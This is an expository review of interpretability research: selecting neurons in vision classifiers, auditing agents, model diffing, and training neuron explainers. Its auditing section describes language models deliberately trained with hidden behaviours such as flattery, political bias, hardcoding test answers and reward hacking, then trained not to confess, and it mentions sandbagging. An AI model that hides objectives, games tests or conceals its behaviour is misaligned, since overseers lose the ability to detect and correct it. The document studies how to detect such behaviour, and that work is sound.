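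Automated interpretation has been used to select neurons in a vision model. MAIA, an AI agent described by Atkinson and Feucht, investigates a neuron by proposing images, looking at the activations and designing further experiments. Its developers applied it to an image classifier trained on Spawrious, a dataset designed to lead classifiers to recognise dog breeds by the background. MAIA picked out neurons that respond to one breed regardless of the background. A simple classifier trained on only these neurons did better on test images than one trained on all the neurons.

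This is a stronger test than most because the outcome didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations. But the same number of neurons chosen by another method might have done as well, since a classifier often improves when it has fewer misleading inputs. Finding out would require comparing searches with and without explanations.

Attribution requires a prompt on which the behaviour occurs, such as a question about decimals that the model gets wrong. Searching explanations doesn't, so researchers can use it to look for signs of behaviours that nobody has triggered yet. Explanations would be hardest to replace in this kind of search, but none of the cases from Llama began with one.

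## Experiments that compare searching with and without explanations

Explanations are worth using in a search only if the search does worse without them. Few researchers have tested this directly. Most of their tests used image classifiers or SAE latents, and in several of these, a rival method that needs no explanations did better.

### Choosing neurons in image classifiers

One comparison of searching with and without explanations involves MAIA's choice of neurons for a dog-breed classifier. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (MIT CSAIL, 2024) describes training pictures in which each breed tends to appear against one background, such as snow or a beach. The test pictures scramble these pairings.

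The researchers first used logistic regression to narrow the 512 neurons in the classifier's last layer to 50. The regression had an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes the weights of less informative neurons to zero. MAIA then experimented on each of the 50 neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to one breed regardless of the background. The researchers compared how well a classifier performed using these 22 neurons and using several other selections of neurons.

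| Neurons | How the researchers chose them | Accuracy on scrambled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | all neurons (the original classifier) | 73.1% |
| 50 | regression | 77.9% |
| 22 | random choice from the 50 | 70.5% (± 5) |
| 22 | regression | 75.7% |
| 22 | MAIA | 83.7% |
| 147 | regression with access to scrambled pictures | 83.0% |
| 22 | regression with access to scrambled pictures | 86.5% |

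Twenty-two randomly chosen neurons did no better than the original classifier, so the improvement can't come from having fewer inputs. MAIA's 22 neurons also beat the regression's 22 by 8 points. Of the total gain of 10.6 points, 4.8 came from the regression's choice of 50 neurons and 5.8 from MAIA's choice among them. Given some scrambled pictures, the regression finds 22 neurons that work even better than MAIA's, so anyone who has such pictures doesn't need MAIA. But MAIA had only the biased pictures, and people who rely on a biased dataset often don't know it is biased.

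It is less clear that explanations produced the gain. MAIA did not read a stored description of each neuron. It got a specific question about each one and made new pictures to answer it. A script could do much the same by generating every breed against every background and recording each neuron's average activation $a_n(b,g)$ for breed $b$ and background $g$. If $\bar a_n(b)$ is the average over backgrounds, the share of the variation that depends on breed alone is

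$$R_n = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_b\bigl(\bar a_n(b)\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}_{b,g}\bigl(a_n(b,g)\bigr)}$$

The script would keep the neurons with $R_n$ close to 1. None of the selections in the table used this rule, so the 5.8 points may come more from the new pictures than from what MAIA wrote about the neurons.

An earlier experiment did use ready-made descriptions. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained MILAN, a captioning model, on people's descriptions of neurons, then used it to repair a classifier that relied on written words. The classifier was a ResNet-18 with ten classes, and half of its 10,000 training pictures had the correct class name in the top-left corner. In the test pictures, the corner contained a random class name, usually a wrong one. The classifier labelled 58.8% of these correctly, compared with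 69.9% of pictures without the misleading text.

MILAN described 1,024 of the classifier's neurons, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed each of these 300 neurons on its own to see how much accuracy fell on validation pictures, then removed them cumulatively, starting with the least important. After 13 removals, accuracy on the misleading pictures had risen by 4.9 points, recovering 44% of the accuracy lost to the text. When they applied the same procedure to all neurons, regardless of description, the gain was less than one point.

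The researchers chose to remove 13 neurons by looking at the test results, which nobody could do in practice. If they had used only the validation pictures to decide when to stop, they would have removed 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points.

The control isn't quite fair. The least important 13 of 1,024 neurons probably do less than the least important 13 of 300, so removing them would change little in either direction. A random 300 neurons, sorted in the same way, would have been a better control. But the sorting probably also made the descriptions look less useful than they are. The validation pictures had the same helpful text as the training pictures, so removing a neuron that the classifier used to read that text would lower validation accuracy. The procedure would remove such neurons late, although they are the ones most worth removing.

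The researchers had added the text to the pictures themselves, so they could easily have searched for these neurons without descriptions. They could have run every picture with and without the text and ranked neurons by the difference in activation. This would probably have worked at least as well as using the descriptions, but it requires knowing about the text. Someone who had never seen the training pictures could still read MILAN's descriptions and wonder why nearly a third of the neurons in an object classifier respond to writing.

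MILAN could do this despite some bad mistakes. It described a neuron that responds to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes", and one that responds to sea life as "similar color patterns". Such errors have little effect on a search for text neurons, as long as MILAN labels those neurons correctly.

Hernandez and colleagues also studied 12 classifiers trained on pictures in which all the faces were blurred. They searched MILAN's descriptions of the neurons for words like "face" and "nose", checked the matches by hand, and counted 142 face neurons, compared with 213 in versions of the same classifiers trained on ordinary pictures. The size of this drop is accurate only if MILAN missed the same share of face neurons in both groups. But even a handful of confirmed face neurons is enough to support the main finding, that blurring doesn't prevent a classifier from learning about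 faces.

They had less success showing that descriptions can identify the most important neurons. They removed the neurons of an ImageNet classifier 2% at a time, in an order based on the wording of the descriptions, and compared this with five random orders. Accuracy fell faster than in random order when they started with neurons whose descriptions contain many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combine very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". However, neurons with many adjectives in their descriptions were most common in early layers and those with mixed descriptions in late layers, while a random order draws on all layers. The wording might therefore only indicate a neuron's layer, which is known without a description.

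### Labels as an aid to finding a hidden behaviour

For language models, the nearest equivalent is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and investigators try to discover it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or pursuing reward in ways its developers hadn't intended. The number of successful teams doesn't show how much any single tool contributed. Such games are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again.

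AI agents can play an auditing game as many times as an experiment needs. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommends bottled water too often, and then checked it. This shows that looking inside a model can lead to a hypothesis, but a single example can't rule out that ordinary questions could have led to it too.

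*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents describing it. They then trained two versions of each resulting model not to confess, one with a milder method and one with a stricter method (KTO) that also used confessions as negative examples.

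The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which does not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It has a helper model write up to 100 text openings, which the target continues as plain text instead of as a chat. Two other tools that also send the target large batches of varied prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%. SAE labels helped little on any of the four types of target. With 896 runs per tool, chance could account for a difference of about four points, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

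Some tools that use the model's internals did better than the labels. On the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessions, the five tools of this kind raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The strongest were activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and a form of steering. On the models with the stricter training, the five tools together did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points for one way of teaching the behaviour and 3.8 points for the other.

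The design of the SAE tool limits what we can conclude about searching from this result. The researchers ran 50 fixed prompts through the model and, at every token, took the 50 most active latents in one layer. Using the latents' published labels, a language model then discarded latents about grammar and other low-level matters and skipped tokens where the labels had no common theme. The agent received the remaining latents.

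It could therefore read labels but not search them, as users of Transluce's Monitor can. Fifty general prompts may also fail to activate the latents that matter. One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped find it. The SAE and its labels were made for the original Llama, so a label might no longer fit after the model's additional training.

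A label search would have avoided the limit to 50 prompts, but the agent would have had to think of Russia before it could find latents about Russia. A list of active latents may well be more useful to an agent that doesn't know what it is looking for, which makes the list's poor result more informative.

Labels did seem to help with one of the 56 models, which expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the labels. If the labels made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would occur in about 0.8% of comparisons. But across 56 models with similar success rates, the chance of at least one such gap would be about a third.

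The agent's reasoning is better evidence that the effect was real. The tool listed latents about AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed up with questions about AI policy until the bias became clear. However, the researchers had tuned the label filter on 12 models, including this one. Three other tools found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

The agent failed on another behaviour even though the labels it saw were relevant. The model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that contains the answers to the test cases. One label was about the format of inputs and outputs in competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for this kind of cheating.

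This matters for judging triage because the audit measures whether the agent names the behaviour, not whether it finds the right units. In the programming case, the tool had arguably picked out a relevant latent, and a researcher who already suspected cheating might have gone straight to it. Sheshadri and colleagues make the more general point that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right one is hard.

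Extra tools can also do harm by changing how an agent spends its time. Agents that read summaries of conversations from another auditing system questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, although they did better on a few behaviours. A long list of neurons with vague or wrong explanations could easily have the same effect, especially if the explanations contain alarming words.

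The investigator in these experiments was a small model. A more capable one might get more out of the labels, but later work on a related question gives little reason to expect this. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, and edited the prompts to find their causes. They then asked agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

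Labels would have the best chance of helping where talking to the model doesn't work. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which investigators with only black-box access couldn't identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). Methods that examine a model's internals might do better, but this result doesn't show that explanations of units would.

### Ranking units by what changed

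Researchers looking for the units behind a newly learned behaviour can often compare the model with an earlier version of itself. This method, called model diffing, doesn't need explanations to rank which units to examine first.

OpenAI's 2025 work on "persona" latents is a well-known example of selecting latents before describing them. It studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers compared the activations of SAE latents before and after this training, selected latents by the change, and then described them. They found latents for misaligned personas that help control the effect.

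Two papers from the University of Oxford show the order of steps in more detail. In Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, the question is what changes inside a language model when it learns to answer questions about pictures. The researchers began with an SAE for the original language model and continued training it on activations from the version that accepts pictures. Because each latent $k$ keeps its place in the list, they could compare its direction $d_k$ before and after:

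$$c_k = \frac{d_k^{\text{before}} \cdot d_k^{\text{after}}}{\lVert d_k^{\text{before}}\rVert\,\lVert d_k^{\text{after}}\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the direction hardly changed. They kept the quarter of latents with the lowest values, then removed any that were inactive on questions about pictures. This left about 5% of more than a million latents.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to three families of models. To find the latents involved in spatial reasoning, it compares questions about positions ("left of", "behind") with questions of all kinds. The share of tokens on which a latent is active must be at least 5 percentage points higher for spatial questions, and its odds of being active must be at least three times as high.

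A latent that is active on 8% of tokens in spatial questions and 2% in general ones would pass, because its odds of being active are about 4.3 times as high in spatial questions. A latent that is active on 40% and 30% would fail, because its odds are only about 1.6 times as high. The researchers also replaced the questions with neutral prompts, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged, and dropped latents that no longer responded. Otherwise they might have kept latents that respond to the word "left" and not to anything in the picture.

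In the model based on Gemma, about 1,400 of 416,000 latents remained. The researchers tested latents by removing their directions from the model's activations. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and an activation vector $y$, this means

$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v$$

Removing one of the ten latents with the largest effects lowered accuracy on questions about spatial relations by 12.3 points on average, and by up to 30.6. Accuracy on general questions about pictures changed by at most one point. So the ranking identified latents with strong and specific effects before anyone had described those latents.

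These figures don't show what share of the 1,400 latents matter, because the ten are the best of the list and each was tested on questions chosen from the examples that activate it most. Batra and colleagues also used thresholds that rule out rarely active latents. A latent that is active on 3% of the tokens in spatial questions can't exceed its general rate by 5 points, even if it is never active anywhere else. A search through explanations has no such minimum and might find it.

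Most of this also applies to neurons. Researchers can measure how much a neuron's activation changes after fine-tuning, as in the safety measure that *SafeSeek* describes. They can also apply the formula for $c_k$ to the neuron's input weights, which requires no SAE and no text. But activations are the more reliable measure, because a neuron's behaviour can change while its own weights stay the same if its inputs from earlier layers change.

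According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues tested diffing by giving an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting methods did. They caution that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Problems that arise gradually over a long training run may leave less obvious traces.

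Systems that accept requests in plain language can still search using activations. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a user can ask for units that respond selectively to Spanish text. One agent looks for units whose activations differ between groups of prompts, and another explains those units. The user's words determine which texts the agent compares, so the system doesn't need an existing explanation for every unit.

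| Basis for ranking | What it requires | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change after fine-tuning | an earlier version of the model | behaviour that was already there |
| Attribution | a prompt on which the behaviour occurs | behaviour that nobody has triggered |
| Contrast between groups of texts | examples with and without the property | properties nobody thought to test |
| Explanations | an explanation of every unit | responses that the explanations omit |

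### Small pools and an untested search

None of the experiments above measured enrichment, but a list that contains a share $s$ of all units can't have an enrichment above $1/s$, even if it includes every relevant unit. MILAN's list of 300 out of 1,024 neurons therefore had an enrichment of at most 3.4, and MAIA's list of 22 out of 50 had at most 2.3. The limit for the 1,400 latents that diffing selected is almost 300.

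These results don't show that diffing was more accurate, because relevant neurons were common in the vision experiments and no method could have achieved a high enrichment there. But explanations have had their clearest successes in small pools, where false alarms add few wrong neurons to the list. If 300 of 1,024 neurons respond to text, a false-alarm rate of 5% adds 36 wrong neurons. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, if only a few hundred neurons were relevant, the same rate would add far more wrong neurons than there are relevant ones.

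The experiment by Huang and colleagues is still the closest to a direct comparison for language model neurons. In it, ranking GPT-2 XL's neurons by activation did far better than ranking them by explanation. But the experiment used older explanations and tested causal effect, which explanations of inputs don't try to describe. It doesn't show how well explanations find neurons that respond to a given topic, which they should be best at.

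To test whether explanations help find relevant neurons, researchers would have to run the same queries on the same model with and without explanations and compare equally long lists of neurons. The strongest alternative to using explanations is to have a language model write contrasting texts for each query. For a query about drug doses, it could write a hundred passages that mention doses and a hundred that discuss medicine without mentioning them. The list would then consist of the neurons in the studied model whose activations differ most between the two sets.

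Explanations would have to show an advantage on queries for which good examples are hard to write. One candidate is a query about a model hiding its intentions, since it is easy to write passages about deception but hard to produce ones where the model is itself deceiving someone. Explanations may have the same problem, because a neuron's top texts can show an explainer that the neuron is active on text about lying, but not whether it would also be active when the model lies.

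Nobody appears to have run the audit with neuron labels either. AuditBench's target models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, while Transluce's neuron descriptions cover the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training the 14 behaviours into the smaller model would make the existing descriptions usable, though it might also make them less accurate. One group of agents could then search the real descriptions, while another used the same tool with the descriptions shuffled among the neurons. If both groups did equally well, the descriptions would have done no more than give the agents new ideas to try.

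## Training explainers on the best-scoring explanations

Transluce's descriptions of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from an explainer trained on machine-written explanations. Choi and colleagues started with GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model whose explanations vary widely in quality. For each neuron in a sample, they had it write many explanations and kept the one with the highest score. They then fine-tuned the model on these explanations, which they had selected by score alone and had not corrected by hand.

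### From fifty guesses to one training example

A neuron in this model can activate positively or negatively, and the two signs can represent different things. For example, one neuron activates most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and most negatively on texts about the Pacific Northwest. The team therefore explained the two signs separately, producing 917,504 explanations. They divided excerpts from a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text into three equal parts: one for writing explanations, one for choosing among them, and one for final tests.

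To write an explanation, GPT-4o-mini read 10 to 20 of the excerpts on which the neuron is most active, with the most active tokens in double braces. This resembles a format that Lee and colleagues had tried, and it led to higher scores than OpenAI's columns of tokens and activations. The prompt also included one solved example from a set of neuron puzzles. The number of excerpts and the solved example changed from one attempt to the next, so that the candidates would differ. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, five of the candidates were, in shortened form:

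| Candidate explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

These scores average 0.25, so choosing the best candidate makes a large difference for this neuron. Selection works only because the candidates differ so much. Scores fell when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, which they suspect made the candidates more alike. They offer the same explanation for the lower scores they got with more solved examples, but it can't fully account for that drop, because scores were lower even with a single candidate.

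Each explanation's score is its simulation score on 25 excerpts from the second part of the data, 20 top-activating and 5 random. Simulating every candidate with OpenAI's method was too slow, because only a large model can do the task from a prompt alone. Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict each token's activation, on a scale from 0 to 10, given an explanation and an excerpt.

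A simulator should learn from accurate explanations, but the team needed a simulator to find out which explanations were accurate, so they trained two in sequence. The first learned from about 2,100 neurons, with each excerpt paired with a randomly chosen candidate explanation. Many of these explanations must have been wrong, but the simulator had to predict real activations. Wrong explanations don't help predict these, so it could learn how words relate to activations only from the explanations that fit. The team then used it to pick the best candidate explanation for each of 2,000 other neurons, and trained the second simulator on these explanations.

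The researchers used the second simulator to make training data for the explainer. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 200,000 candidate explanations, 50 for each sign of another 2,000 randomly chosen neurons, and the simulator selected the best one for each sign, leaving about 4,000. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce these selected explanations when given the excerpts. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates for each sign of every neuron in Llama, and the researchers added the best of each 25 to the public database.

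They repeated the last step with a smaller student, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database's explanations of 8,000 neurons. It scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini, but the team still used GPT-4o-mini for the database because it was faster with the hardware they had. Explaining the whole model cost $15,951 in GPT-4o-mini fees and $5,174 for simulation, or about $0.046 per neuron in total.

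### What the training added

Choi and colleagues compared the results with explanations written by a person. Four people tried the task, and the one who scored consistently higher, a co-author, explained 100 randomly chosen neurons in six hours. The annotator saw the same excerpts as the explainer and could check each attempt with the simulator and revise it. For each neuron, the researchers selected the human explanation and the machine explanation that scored best on the second part of the data, then compared the two on the third.

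| Simulator | Machine | Human | Neurons on which the machine scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The fine-tuned simulator had learned from explanations by a very similar explainer, so it could have become familiar with that explainer's phrasing, which would give the machine an advantage unrelated to accuracy. The larger Llama in the second row had no such training and only followed OpenAI's simulation prompt. With it, the machine's lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but all scores fell by more than a third, so the lead was about 11% of the human score in both cases. The evidence is weaker with the larger model (a p-value of 0.02, compared with $4 \times 10^{-9}$), but familiar phrasing evidently doesn't account for most of the lead.

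The machine's lead of 0.06 over the annotator might come from its larger number of attempts, 25 per neuron compared with about three. If the quality of explanations for one neuron is normally distributed, the best of 25 is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is only 0.85 above it. A standard deviation of about 0.05 would then be enough to produce the lead, even if the machine's average explanation were no better than the annotator's. This calculation is rough because the annotator revised each attempt instead of starting afresh. Still, because the machine had more attempts, the comparison supports the whole procedure, including selection, and not the trained explainer by itself.

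For the explainer, the more informative comparison is with GPT-4o-mini before training, which would need about 150 candidates to reach the score that the trained model reaches with 50. The 150 figure appears to be an extrapolation, because the published curve for the untrained model is based on at most 50 candidates. If scores are normally distributed, going from 50 to 150 candidates raises the expected best score by 0.4 standard deviations, so training improved the score by about that much. This gain is modest, but it came from only 4,000 examples.

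The average score of the best candidate rises quickly with more candidates, then flattens towards a ceiling. The fitted ceiling was higher for each student than for the teacher whose explanations it had learned from. Training that only made the explainer more consistent should not have raised the ceiling, so the increase suggests that the student writes some explanations the teacher would hardly ever have found. However, the scores in all these curves come from the simulator that selected the training data.

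Choi and colleagues don't report results for a student trained on randomly chosen candidate explanations, so some of the gain could come from practice with the task rather than from selecting the best explanations. Fine-tuning of any kind might teach a model to write in the expected form.

### What a trained simulator can reward

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between wording and activations that people can't see. Suppose GPT-4o-mini tends to write "specific terms in context" when a neuron is active on commas. A person would learn nothing about commas from that phrase, but a simulator trained on many such pairs could use it to predict activations on commas, so the phrase would score well. It would then be selected as training data, and the explainer would learn to use it. Someone searching the explanations for neurons that respond to punctuation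 would miss these neurons.

A trained simulator can also score well while making little use of the explanation. Chen trained a small text model to predict where SAE latents of GPT-2 small are active, using their explanations and the excerpts that Neuronpedia stores. It scored 0.526 on latents it hadn't seen. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On ordinary web text, where the strongest activation isn't always in the middle of the excerpt, the score of the model trained with explanations dropped to 0.193.

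*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a similar problem with explanations of text classifiers. It proposes that language models acting as simulators often solve the classification task directly, so the explanation makes only a small difference to their predictions.

Transluce's web excerpts start at random points, so its simulator probably couldn't rely on position as much as Chen's could. It might still have learned which tokens tend to activate neurons in general. That would inflate a score of 0.61 but have little effect on which explanations are selected for training, because predictions that don't depend on the explanation are the same for every candidate. The hidden links are a bigger concern because they can change which candidate wins. It is reassuring that the machine's explanations still scored higher with the larger Llama, which had no chance to learn such links.

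Four-fifths of the test excerpts are top-activating, so neither simulator does much to guard against overly broad explanations, and the student picks up this shared error in training. Choi and colleagues noticed the problem when they used the descriptions, because some "bible" neurons were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They concluded that steering would benefit from a score that rewards precision.

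Choi and colleagues suggest keeping a simulator's predictions close to people's by collecting the activations that people predict from an explanation and training the simulator on those. Nobody appears to have done this for neurons, but *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach in another setting. It trains five small networks to predict what people decide after reading a text and an explanation, then uses the predictions as the reward for training an explainer. The networks predicted 71% of decisions correctly on texts they hadn't seen.

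### Rewards from the subject model

Explanations can also be scored using the subject model's real activations, as in the generation score. *SAGE* (2025) tested explanations of SAE latents this way but did not train an explainer. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations as a training signal.

Their explainer also describes SAE latents, but it receives the latent's direction instead of activating texts. The researchers add this direction to the explainer's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt. This requires the explainer's activations to have the same number of dimensions as the subject model's, so they used the instruction-tuned version of each subject model as its explainer. They first trained the explainer to imitate between 10,000 and 40,000 explanations per layer, written by GPT-4o-mini and taken from Neuronpedia.

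For thousands of other latents, the explainer then wrote six candidates each, and another model wrote four short texts for every candidate. The score of a candidate $e$ is the highest activation that any of its texts $T(e)$ produces:

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T(e)} a(t)$$

The researchers paired the best candidate with the highest-scoring one that scored at least 15% lower. If the six scores were 40, 36, 33, 20, 0 and 0, they would pair the candidates scoring 40 and 33. The candidate with 36 is too close to the best, and those with 0 would be too easy to reject. If the scores hardly differed, or even the best was low, they left the latent out of the training data. As a result, the method can't correct a mistake that all six candidates share.

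Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these pairs to make the explainer more likely to write the winner $y_w$ and less likely to write the loser $y_l$. It minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the explainer assigns to an explanation, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this round of training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the winner twice as likely and the loser half as likely lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626. Transluce's explainer saw only winners, whereas this one also learns from plausible explanations that failed. After one round, He and colleagues had the improved explainer write new candidates and trained it again.

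They tested the explainer on 300 unseen latents from each of two layers in Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. Generative accuracy is the share of ten new sentences that activate the latent to at least half of its highest recorded value. An explanation passes the input test if texts written to fit it activate the latent more, on average, than unrelated texts do. For the output test, a judge model reads three sets of texts, one generated with this latent amplified and two with random latents amplified, and has to pick the set that matches the explanation. The first three columns below are averages over the six layers, in per cent.

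| Explanations | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test | Correct choices by people, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracles | 23.4 | 49.7 | 60.2 | 31.7 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 31.0 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 | 37.3 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 43.7 |

SAEExplainer's explanations clearly outperformed the ones it had first learned to imitate, but its lead over stronger models' explanations was smaller. In layer 15 of Llama, for example, its generative accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 55.7% for Claude's explanations. He and colleagues tested the statistical significance of its lead only against GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.

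The method also needs a lot of data. For each layer of Gemma 2 9B, training used 15,000 of the 16,384 latents. The study doesn't show whether an explainer trained on one layer would work on another.

He and colleagues illustrate the improvement with two latents. The first, number 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, had a Neuronpedia explanation about coding syntax and web development. A sentence about HTML written to fit this explanation didn't activate the latent at all. SAEExplainer's explanation named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries and terms. A sentence written to fit that explanation produced an activation of 135.5, well above the highest value on record, 80.6.

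The second is number 31936 in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 had explained it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence about an analyst who checks figures did not activate it. SAEExplainer explained it as film titles that contain the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles reached an activation of 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum of 3.0.

He et al. take these high values as confirmation of the explanations. The values do show that the latent responds strongly to something in the sentence, but the sentence contains "Hates" three times, and nothing in the example shows that the film titles matter. Testing the latent on a sentence without a film title, such as "She hates Mondays", would help settle this. GPT-5's explanation was partly right, since "hates" is one of the verbs it covers, but it was far too broad to be useful.

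### Better explanations or only better scores

The worry that an explainer will learn to exploit its metric predates both methods. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that, for any metric, one can define an explainer that optimizes it. The paper also mentions Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it.

A gain on the training metric is therefore weak evidence that the explanations have improved. This applies to most of Transluce's curves and to SAEExplainer's generative accuracy, which is close to its reward. SAEExplainer did use a different prompt to write the test sentences, so the explainer can't have succeeded merely by fitting the training prompt.

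Transluce's best answer is the comparison under the second simulator. Transluce also checked how much of the score came from luck in the choice of excerpts. For 100 neurons, the selected explanations scored only about 0.04 lower on the third part of the data than on the part used to select them. That rules out serious overfitting to particular excerpts, but it doesn't test for a preference for broad explanations, because both parts have the same mix of excerpts.

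The most convincing result for He and colleagues is the test with people. Three annotators read an explanation and chose between two texts, one that activated the latent strongly and one on a similar subject that didn't activate it at all. Guessing would give 25 correct choices out of 50, GPT-4o-mini's explanations gave 31.0, and SAEExplainer's gave 43.7. Because people read the explanations, a code that only models can read would have been useless, and because the texts had similar subjects, explanations that were too broad scored worse. With only 50 latents, SAEExplainer's lead of three over Claude could easily be due to chance, but its lead of almost 13 over GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the original training labels, is too large for that.

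The output test supports the same conclusion, because the reward didn't depend on what happens when researchers amplify a latent. In layer 15 of Llama, the first round of DPO raised the share of explanations that passed this test by 5 points, compared with 20 points for the input test. One would expect a smaller gain if part of the improvement was specific to the kind of test used as the reward.

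He and colleagues made selection stricter in one layer of Gemma 2 9B by raising the number of candidates per latent from two to six and then ten. Each increase raised generative accuracy but lowered the share of explanations that passed the output test. They think rewarding the strongest activation pushes the explainer towards narrow trigger words and away from the latent's wider meaning. They settled on six candidates as a compromise.

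Narrow explanations hurt triage by lowering recall. An explanation that mentions only film titles containing "Hates" will not come up in a search for hostile language, even if the latent activates on all kinds of hostile remarks. The test with people would detect this only when the activating text fell outside the explanation, and the other tests in the table wouldn't detect it at all.

Taking the maximum over four texts also lets an explainer hedge without losing reward. If an explanation lists three unrelated guesses and one is right, a single successful text is enough for the full reward.

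More specific explanations at least make it easier to tell latents apart. From all pairs among 2,000 latents, He and colleagues took the 10% whose directions were least alike and counted how many were also in the 10% with the most similar explanations. If the two kinds of similarity were unrelated, the share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for GPT-4o-mini's explanations, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. GPT-4o-mini's explanations often give unrelated latents the same vague label.

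A reward based on the strongest activation could do more harm for neurons than for latents. If a polysemantic neuron responds strongly to citations and a little less strongly to recipes, an explanation that mentions only citations gets the full reward. Adding recipes can't raise the reward and might lower it, if some of the four texts are then about recipes and the rest happen to activate the neuron weakly. Adding recipes would raise the simulation score, as long as they appear among the top excerpts. The two scores fail in opposite directions, so selecting explanations that do well on both might produce better training data than using either score alone, though neither study tried this.

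### Reinforcement learning and private codes

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning proper the explainer keeps writing new explanations and adjusts after each batch of rewards. This gives it more chances to find flaws in the reward. The published examples from 2025 and 2026 mostly explain things other than neurons. For instance, *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains language models to explain their own behaviour and scores each explanation by how well an external simulator or judge can use it to predict what the model does.

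The closest relatives of neuron explainers are natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They describe a whole activation vector at one token instead of a single unit. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) outlines, the method adapts two copies of the subject model. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector $x$ into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector $\hat x$. The reward for the text is

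$$R = -\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$$

up to a constant factor. Nobody needs to label anything, because the original vector serves as the answer key.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes in detail a version for Qwen3-8B, an open model. After initial supervised training, the verbalizer writes eight descriptions of each activation. A method called GRPO makes descriptions more likely if their reward is above the average for the eight, and less likely if it is below. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activation from these descriptions. Training runs for 500 rounds.

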